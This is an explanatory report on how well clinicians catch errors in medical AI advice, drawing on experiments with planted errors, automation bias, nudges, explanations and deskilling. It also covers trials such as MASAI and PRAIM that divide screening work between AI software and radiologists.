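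Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so switching to its answer always turned a correct decision into an error. Over the session, the judge-first group's initial judgments did not become significantly less accurate, but their confidence in those judgments fell significantly, and faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

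The 13-point gap between the groups in the last block is little more than one recording per participant, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Because the blocks came in the same order for everyone, fatigue could have contributed to the decline, but it is unlikely to be the main cause because the accuracy of first judgments stayed steady. Malfunctions in hospitals may be slower and subtler than a fall from 90% to zero within 40 recordings, and clinicians there have more to distract them.

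### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran a similar test with written advice, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

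Physicians who received unchanged ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases may have been about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

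The trial measured how much worse physicians did with wrong AI advice than with right advice. Because it had no group that worked without AI, it cannot show whether physicians with a flawed AI did worse than they would have done alone. Other evidence suggests that they can do worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy below its level without AI.

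### Intensive care physicians and dangerous doses

Clinicians were much better at rejecting bad advice in a simulation by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive care physicians each visited six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. The physician assessed the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. The physician then saw the AI's recommended doses and could revise the original choice. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

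The researchers invented the AI's recommendations. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations and 29% for safe ones, but only the 92% also counts physicians who let the advice through and asked for a senior opinion.

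Junior physicians made up for some of their inexperience by asking for help. They asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians, and the two groups stopped or escalated similar shares of the unsafe advice. In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, were persuaded to accept the unsafe doses.

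The 29% matters because dangerous advice should be rare. If one in 100 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones in every 1,000. Those 287 are not necessarily errors, because nobody knows the best dose for each patient with sepsis, and a physician who replaces one safe dose with another has done no harm. But the interruptions would take up staff time, and if the AI were better than its users, frequent rejection would deprive patients of that benefit. Medical Economics describes a wider tendency called algorithm aversion, in which people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

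Advice could also influence physicians who rejected it. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what the physicians had chosen, so even a weak influence could produce a larger change. Fluid doses, however, shifted more after safe advice.

### Why the results differ

Readers can directly count how many AI errors clinicians caught in the mammogram, heart-sound and sepsis experiments, but not in the trial in Pakistan, because it reported scores for reasoning.

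| Task | Type of error | What clinicians could check it against | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring mammograms | Wrong suspicion score | The image | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| Classifying heart sounds, last block | "Normal" for "abnormal", or the reverse | The recording, with a mismatched display | 58% |
| Choosing doses for sepsis | Extreme overdose or underdose | Examination, chart, monitor and own dose | 83% |

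Much of the difference probably comes from how visible the error is. A physician who knows a drug's usual range can see that a recommended dose is far outside it. But the word "normal" beside a heart-sound recording looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their use of extreme doses may overstate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice. Errors in a language model's text may be closer to the heart-sound case, since NEJM Clinician warns that they can sound plausible.

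The intensive care physicians also had more evidence of their own. They could examine the mannequin and read the chart, while the heart-sound participants had one recording and a few facts about the patient. Choosing a dose before seeing the advice may have helped the physicians, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because half of the heart-sound participants also judged first. A lack of time pressure cannot fully explain it either, since the heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they liked.

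Participants were also told different things about the AI. The heart-sound participants heard that it was 96% accurate. Festor and colleagues told their physicians that the system had done well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it on new patients, which gave them a reason to be sceptical. They also asked explicitly whether the physician would stop the advice, which could itself have prompted a closer look. No experiment varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Having specialists as reviewers is not enough reason for a hospital to expect to catch 83% of errors.

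### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The argument for having clinicians judge first is that the AI's answer cannot anchor a judgment they have already made. The evidence is mixed. Xu found that people defer more when they see the AI's answer first, which supports this argument, but the heart-sound result does not. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a trial, and physicians scored slightly higher when the AI went first, though that AI gave mostly good advice.

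Having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's suggestion may involve a trade-off. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards. A clinician who has already made up her mind may resist good advice as well as bad. If so, judging first would be most useful when the AI is unreliable and could be a drawback when it is very accurate.

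An independent answer also helps only if a conflict with the AI's answer leads to useful action. The heart-sound participants had to settle each conflict alone, and in the last block those who judged first often sided with the AI. In the intensive care simulation, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe advice, or 92% counting the cases where they asked for a senior opinion. A hospital could require a second opinion whenever the clinician's first judgment differs from the AI's answer, but neither study tested such a rule.

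Judging first takes longer, since the clinician must do the whole task and then consider the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this effort may help clinicians keep their skills even if it doesn't improve the decision at hand.

### Warnings attached to each answer

A behavioural nudge changes how people see a choice without restricting their options. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases with or without the nudge. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and three of the six contained deliberate errors.

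The nudge had two parts. Physicians first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to give them realistic expectations. Each recommendation then came with a red, yellow or green light and a numerical accuracy rating, which was the average of judgments by three language models from different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

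The lower end of that range would be a small gain. Physicians in both groups also faced planted errors in half of their cases, so there were many errors to flag. If errors were rare, most lights would be green, and any false warnings could outnumber the true ones. The trial cannot show which part of the nudge worked. The heart-sound study suggests that a general statement about accuracy is not enough and may increase reliance on the AI, so the case-by-case rating seems the more likely cause.

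The rating also moves part of the checking from the physician to other AI systems, which helps if the systems make different mistakes. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. ChatGPT's own errors may be harder to detect, because models trained on similar text can be wrong in the same way. If all of them agreed on a wrong diagnosis, the physician would see a green light beside it. Testing the nudge on errors that models actually make would show how serious this problem is. The study is a preprint, and the researchers say they will release the data when a journal publishes it.

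### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help because a clinician who can follow the AI's reasoning can find the step where it goes wrong. Spitzer and colleagues tested three formats of GPT-4 output with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three groups received a plain answer, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning.

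The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI. The plain answer and the list produced gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, neither statistically significant. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than every group of radiologists.

Radiologists adopted the AI's mistakes most often when it gave a list of five possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying justification was correct, compared with 25% to 31% for a wrong plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop looking for other possibilities.

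Radiologists were not noticeably better at rejecting GPT-4's errors when it showed step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a plain answer. They followed a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases with the reasoning, and about as often with the plain answer. They followed correct answers more often with the reasoning, in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 90% with the plain answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, on 80% of cases instead of 75%. Most of the advantage over the plain answer therefore seems to have come from GPT-4 giving more correct answers and radiologists being more willing to follow them. The figures on wrong advice are rough, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases with the reasoning and five with the plain answer.

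Spitzer and colleagues ran several checks on their main result. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, but that restriction removed many of the cases in which the AI's help made a difference.

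Other studies give less reason to rely on explanations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased AI output greatly reduced the benefit to physicians and that adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes an experiment in which a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points despite its explanations. This appears to be the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 572 clinicians assessed written cases of hospital patients with acute breathing problems, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

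Eye tracking offers a possible reason. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 physicians in the sepsis simulation whose eye movements they could record. The physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but nearly all the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, and Festor and colleagues found that they did not go back to the chart or monitor more often either. The physicians seem to have recognised a dangerous dose by its size, without tracing the error to its source. With only 19 participants, the study could have missed a real difference.

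The physicians nevertheless rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, and their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it. Spitzer and colleagues also found that radiologists considered the three formats about equally helpful, although accuracy differed between formats. A hospital that chooses an explanation format based on staff preference could choose one that makes errors harder to catch.

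### Training

The physicians in Pakistan had practised evaluating AI output for 20 hours, but planted errors still lowered their scores considerably. Training of that kind is therefore not enough, though it may still help. The trial cannot show whether or how much it helps, because every participant had taken the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, also enrolled only physicians who already had AI training.

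AI training can help clinicians get more from good advice without teaching them to recognise bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models help physicians more when they have had AI training. Trained physicians may ask the model better questions, or they may follow its advice more readily, in which case they would catch fewer of its errors. To measure how training affects oversight, a trial would have to assign it at random and then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice.

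The content of the training probably matters too. Festor and colleagues suspect that a short briefing on the arguments the nurse used would have prevented the two physicians from giving way, though they did not test this. Schlicker and colleagues recommend testing cognitive forcing again under other conditions, including training that clearly specifies the clinician's role as overseer. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with diagnostic practice using a chatbot. Exercises like this could expose students to convincing AI errors before they encounter such errors with patients.

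### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A hospital usually cannot directly observe what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch, because reviewers can agree with the AI without checking its answers. The experiments on mammograms, heart sounds and sepsis avoided this problem by planting errors. A hospital could do the same by adding a few outputs it knows are wrong to a reviewer's normal queue and counting how many she corrects. These experiments are only indirect evidence for that practice, because they used planted errors to study clinicians and did not test them as a routine safeguard.

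Measuring reviewers' catch rate precisely would take many planted errors. If reviewers caught 30 out of 50, the measured rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Narrowing that range to five points either side would take about 370 errors. A department that handles 100 cases a day and plants two errors daily would need 25 working days to reach 50 and about nine months to reach 370. The hospital would also need to include outputs known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to be perfect.

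The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers would probably catch most extreme drug doses, but that would reveal little about how often they notice a line missing from a summary. The AI's mistakes on past patients whose diagnoses are now certain would be better test material than invented ones. Planting errors also exposes reviewers to more errors, which may make them more alert. That would be good for patients, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the planting continued.

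The main danger is that a planted error could reach a patient. Images from past patients, placed in a reading queue under a test identity, are fairly safe because no one is waiting for treatment. A wrong dose planted in a live prescription would need a separate block to stop it if the reviewer approved it, and if that block failed, the patient could be injured.

### Loss of skill and repeated exposure

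Clinicians need their own skill to recognise a bad answer, and routine use of AI may reduce that skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after AI had become part of their routine colonoscopies. In their 2025 paper, they warn of a risk of lost skill. Schlicker and colleagues cite the paper for the concern that long reliance on accurate AI erodes manual diagnostic skill and lowers confidence.

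The Polish study was observational, without random assignment of doctors to use AI, so changes in patients, workload or staffing could account for some of the difference in performance. A randomized comparison would have to keep some doctors away from AI for months while their colleagues used it. The possible loss also has to be weighed against the benefit. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 trials that found colonoscopies with AI reveal more polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Patients could benefit while the AI is working and be worse off when it is unavailable or wrong.

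Trainees may face a different problem because they have less skill to fall back on. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that students who treat a language model as a source of answers may not develop the ability to generate and revise possible diagnoses. This warning rests mainly on opinion pieces and surveys, which are weaker evidence than measurements of trainees' performance over time.

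Most trials could not detect either problem. The sepsis simulation took about an hour per physician, and the trial in Pakistan allowed 75 minutes. A clinician who uses AI every day for a year may come to trust it too much, ignore its alerts or learn when it is reliable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour.

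Wang and Baiocchi distinguish four effects, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose that, after a year, clinicians who have never used AI diagnose 80% of cases correctly. Those using it for the first time that day get 88% right, and those who have used it all year get 84% right. If the hospital takes the AI away from the year-long users, they get 75% right.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
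|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of AI against never having used it | 88 − 80 = +8 points |
| Habituation | A year of use against first use | 84 − 88 = −4 points |
| Global | A year of use against never having used it | 84 − 80 = +4 points |
| Skilling | AI removed after a year against never having used it | 75 − 80 = −5 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-day trial would find a gain of 8 points, twice the gain after a year. A hospital that measured only the global effect would see that AI still helped, but would miss that half the initial benefit had disappeared and that its doctors had become less accurate without it.

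Randomizing each case, so that the same clinician uses AI for some patients and not for others, can also give the wrong answer. Her unaided decisions are meant to show what happens without AI, but using it may already have changed how she works. If mixed use affected her as much as constant use does in the example, her lost skill would make the gain from AI look like 9 points (84% versus 75%) instead of 4.

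Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial with four groups of clinicians. One group always has AI, one never does, one starts using it at staggered times, and one stops at staggered times. Clinicians who have just started show the immediate effect of AI, and those who have just stopped show any loss of skill. Splitting clinicians into four groups makes each estimate less precise, so a trial that only needs the global effect is more efficient with two groups. The method also assumes that the AI does not change during the trial and recommends a single decision each time, which is not true of many language models.

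## Dividing cases between AI and clinicians

A clinician who reviews every AI output spends most of her time on cases the AI got right. Under deferral, the AI passes her only some of the cases, so she has more time for each. But she cannot correct errors in cases she never sees, so the share of the AI's errors she catches can be no higher than the share contained in the cases she receives.

Researchers have tested deferral most thoroughly in breast screening. Most organised programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus or arbitration process usually settles whether to recall the woman for more tests, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. The second radiologist can catch a cancer that the first one missed, and the discussion filters out some false alarms. Double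 reading takes a great deal of radiologists' time, even though nearly all the images are normal. It also still misses cancers. Germany's programme found only about 70% of them between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

### From a score to a number of readers

The software gives each mammogram a score, which is higher the more the image resembles those of women with cancer. Two thresholds can then divide the images into three groups:

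- Below the lower threshold, the AI's "normal" stands and no radiologist reads the image.
- Between the thresholds, one radiologist reads it.
- Above the upper threshold, two radiologists read it.

A programme can also use a single threshold and do without one of the groups. If a is the share of images that nobody reads and b is the share that one radiologist reads, the saving compared with double reading of every image is:

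cut in readings = a + b/2

For 10,000 women, double reading takes 20,000 readings. If 90% of the women get one reader and 10% get two, radiologists do 9,000 + 2,000 = 11,000 readings, a cut of 45%. To cut readings by more than 50%, a programme has to leave some images to the AI alone.

Raising a threshold saves work but leaves more disease below it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, using past mammograms. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have such a cancer and that 1,000 women score 10. About 52 of the cancers would be in the high-scoring group and 8 in the other 9,000 women. If one radiologist would miss a tenth of the cancers and a second would catch them, second readings would find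 about five extra cancers in the high-scoring group and about one among the other women. Skipping second readings for the 9,000 may miss somewhat more than that, since cancers with low scores may also be harder for a radiologist to see.

If scores of 9 and 10 each covered a tenth of the women, a programme could recover part of that loss by giving both groups two readers, which would take 12,000 readings instead of 11,000. A software update can have a similar effect without a change in the threshold. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, which would halve the number left with a single reader in the example, from about eight to four. But both versions gave a score of 10 to about 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a screening that did not detect them.

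How many saved readings are worth one missed cancer is a value judgment, like the threshold for a suspicious mole.

### The MASAI trial

In Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software scored mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. About 90% of the examinations had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers as they read.

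A radiologist read every image in both groups, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. Its score determined only whether a second radiologist would also read the image.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the researchers' three published analyses. In the early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the full trial, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, a 29% increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. The reading workload fell by 44.2%, close to the 45% in the worked example.

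A method that finds more cancers is not necessarily better, because some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have harmed the woman. A single reader might also overlook dangerous cancers while the software picks up harmless ones. The trial therefore took interval cancers as its main outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the results, and *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* (The ASCO Post) gives the size of each group.

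| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or higher (larger than 2 cm or more advanced) | 38 | 48 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result met the margin narrowly. AusDoc's headline, that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12%, claims more than the trial established. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, notes that the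 reduction was not statistically significant. Gommers and colleagues report fewer invasive and fewer larger interval cancers with AI, but did not test these differences.

The gain in sensitivity with AI, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant, but roughly two-thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening and only a third from fewer cancers surfacing afterwards. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the ones that surfaced afterwards (interval cancers). For 10,000 women, that is 64 out of about 80 with AI and 50 out of about 68 without it. If AI had not changed the interval cancer rate, the 14 extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

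The totals also differ by about 12 cancers per 10,000 women, although random assignment should have given the groups nearly the same amount of disease. Without AI, radiologists would probably have found some of the AI group's extra cancers at the next screening round, and others may be overdiagnosed. The European position paper leans towards a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That fits earlier detection but does not rule out overdiagnosis, which none of the three analyses measured. Results from the next round would help to distinguish the two, because if AI had only found cancers earlier, the AI group should then have fewer left to find.

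### PRAIM and the warning after a "normal" reading

In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every woman's mammograms, and AI was used to direct their attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the examinations of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. The software came from the German company Vara, which employs some of the researchers. It tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist first read the images without further help from the AI. If she judged them unsuspicious, an alert, which the study calls a safety net, marked the suspect region and asked her to accept or reject the suggestion.

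The warning limited automation bias because it came only after the radiologist had made her own judgment. The "normal" tag lacked this safeguard because she could see it before she opened the images. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination with the tag and 30 seconds on one with neither tag nor warning.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the warning appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, recalled 541 women as a result and found 204 cancers, about one in eight of all the cancers in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the other radiologist might have noticed some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

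After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. These results depend heavily on the adjustment because the radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four views together. Suspicious examinations therefore tended to end up in the comparison group.

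Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and changed their analysis to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall into either group. Before the adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 in the other group, and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, compared with 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment. Several checks supported the method, including a test for an effect where there should have been none, which found almost nothing. But only random assignment could have balanced unrecorded differences, such as whether radiologists turned to the AI when they were tired.

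PRAIM also cannot yet show whether finding the extra cancers benefited the women screened. Most of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. Radiologists found 1.4 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Figures for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, would require two to three years of follow-up.

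### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Radiologists in PRAIM still read the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. Of the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women and found cancer in 20, all of whom the AI had missed. Further tests found no cancer in the other 1,885, so the AI was apparently right about them, and there were about 94 false alarms for each cancer found. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination, so reading each one twice would take about 3,400 hours, or some 170 hours of radiologists' time per cancer found.

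Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the AI's "normal" classifications had been final, radiologists' reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%. The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than double reading without AI and recalled 15% fewer women. Alexander Katalinic, a co-author of the study, considers it justifiable to give up human double reading when AI is in use, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe?*

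The calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged images. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed would appear later as interval cancers. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as they did in the study, though their habits might change if they no longer saw the easy ones.

A Spanish trial tested the rule on new patients. Researchers applied two strategies to the same routine mammograms from 31,301 women, taken between March 2022 and January 2024. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI's "normal" was final for low-risk images and two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to the abstract that France's Institut national du cancer reproduces. Every mammogram had the standard double reading, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

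Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women, and left about two-thirds of the examinations unread by radiologists. The share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer stayed about the same. PRAIM's estimate was 15% fewer recalls, so a programme cannot assume that taking radiologists off the normal images will reduce false alarms. The result also depends on the software, the threshold and how radiologists work with the remaining images.

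### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, so people with the disease need regular eye examinations. In autonomous screening, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the retina, and software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. Specialists see the patients it refers, and nobody reads the other patients' images, except perhaps in a later audit.

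The pivotal trial that supported the system's 2018 authorisation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested the software on 900 people with diabetes. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives its sensitivity as 87.2% and its specificity as 90.7%, which met the trial's preset targets with no specialist checking the images at the point of care. These figures are historical and do not describe current software.

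At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes needed a specialist, the software would find 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer 84 people who didn't need a specialist. Specialists would examine 171 patients instead of 1,000. They could correct the 84 false alarms but none of the 13 misses.

The software misses 13 of every 100 patients with the disease, but many patients never have the specialist examination. If eye specialists missed nothing but only 60 of those 100 patients attended, they would find 60 cases and the software would find 87. On these figures, the software finds more disease whenever fewer than 87% of patients complete an examination with a specialist.

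In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% went on to see a specialist.

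The trial was small, involved young people, and measured whether patients were examined, not whether they kept their sight. But it shows why autonomy can make sense for this task. Many patients would otherwise have had no examination, whereas Swedish and German women already had two radiologists reading every mammogram. The benefit would be smaller in a health system where nearly everyone attends examinations.

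### AI-only reports on normal chest X-rays

The same idea is harder to apply to chest X-rays than to screening mammograms, which are used to answer one question. A chest X-ray can show pneumonia, a collapsed lung, heart failure, a tumour, a broken rib or a misplaced tube, and calling it normal means ruling out all of them. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that issues reports without a radiologist for chest X-rays it classes as normal.

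Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran a commercial system on past X-rays of 1,529 patients in Denmark and compared its results with the judgment of specialist chest radiologists. The system flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with about 72% for the original hospital reports. The system could safely clear 120 of the 429 normal images, or 28%, so autonomous reporting would have removed about 8% of all X-rays from the radiologists' workload.

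Despite the system's very high sensitivity, 10 of the 130 images it cleared were abnormal, or one in 13. In PRAIM, radiologists found a cancer in only about one in 5,800 of the mammograms tagged as normal. The two rates do not measure the same harm, because abnormal chest X-rays in the Danish sample included minor findings. But most of the difference comes from who was examined. Hospital patients with chest complaints often have something wrong, whereas women who attend screening seldom do. Letting AI clear images on its own is safest, and saves the most work, where nearly everyone is healthy.

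Because Plesner and colleagues used past images, no patient's care changed, and the study cannot show whether AI-only reports are safe in practice.

### What screening programmes allow in late 2026

Britain still requires two specialists to read each breast screening. In November 2026 the National Health Service (NHS) began inviting women to a trial called EDITH, which will run at 30 sites for about three years and include nearly 700,000 women. It will test whether one specialist is enough for most images when AI helps, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Peter Johnson, the NHS's national clinical director for cancer, said a specialist would still see every scan. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's leaders, says in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that NHS staff will make all clinical decisions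 and that her team has tested four AI systems for accuracy.

Staff shortages are part of the reason for dividing cases between AI and clinicians. LBC reports that more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiology workforce will retire by 2030, while it has grown by an average of only 2% in the past five years.

Germany's binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, according to Eisemann and colleagues. They want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading may replace human double reading, with an assessment of the risks and legal consequences. Denmark's Capital Region already uses AI in its breast screening programme, as do some clinics in Hungary and the United States, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. After the Danish programme introduced AI, radiologists' reading workload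 fell by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women. These figures compare the periods before and after the introduction of AI, so other changes in the programme could explain part of the improvement.

In 2018 the FDA allowed AI results for eye disease to be used in ordinary care without a doctor reading the image, which none of these European breast programmes yet does. One reason may be that an autonomous eye examination gives many patients a test they would otherwise miss, whereas an autonomous mammogram report removes a reading that women already have.

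### Which division has the strongest evidence

The table shows how researchers tested each way of dividing the work and what they measured. It includes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. One radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls.

| Division of work | Main evidence | Basis of the comparison | Furthest outcome measured |
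|---|---|---|---|
| One reader for low scores, two for high | MASAI | Random assignment | Interval cancers |
| Two readers, with an AI warning | PRAIM | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Cancers found, recalls |
| AI in place of one reader | ScreenTrustCAD | Both methods on the same women | Cancers found, recalls |
| No reader for low-risk mammograms | Spanish trial | Both methods on the same women | Cancers found, recalls |
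| No reader unless the AI flags eye disease | Pivotal trial, Wolf and colleagues | Accuracy test, then random assignment | Completed examinations |
| No reader for normal chest X-rays | Plesner and colleagues | Past images | Accuracy |

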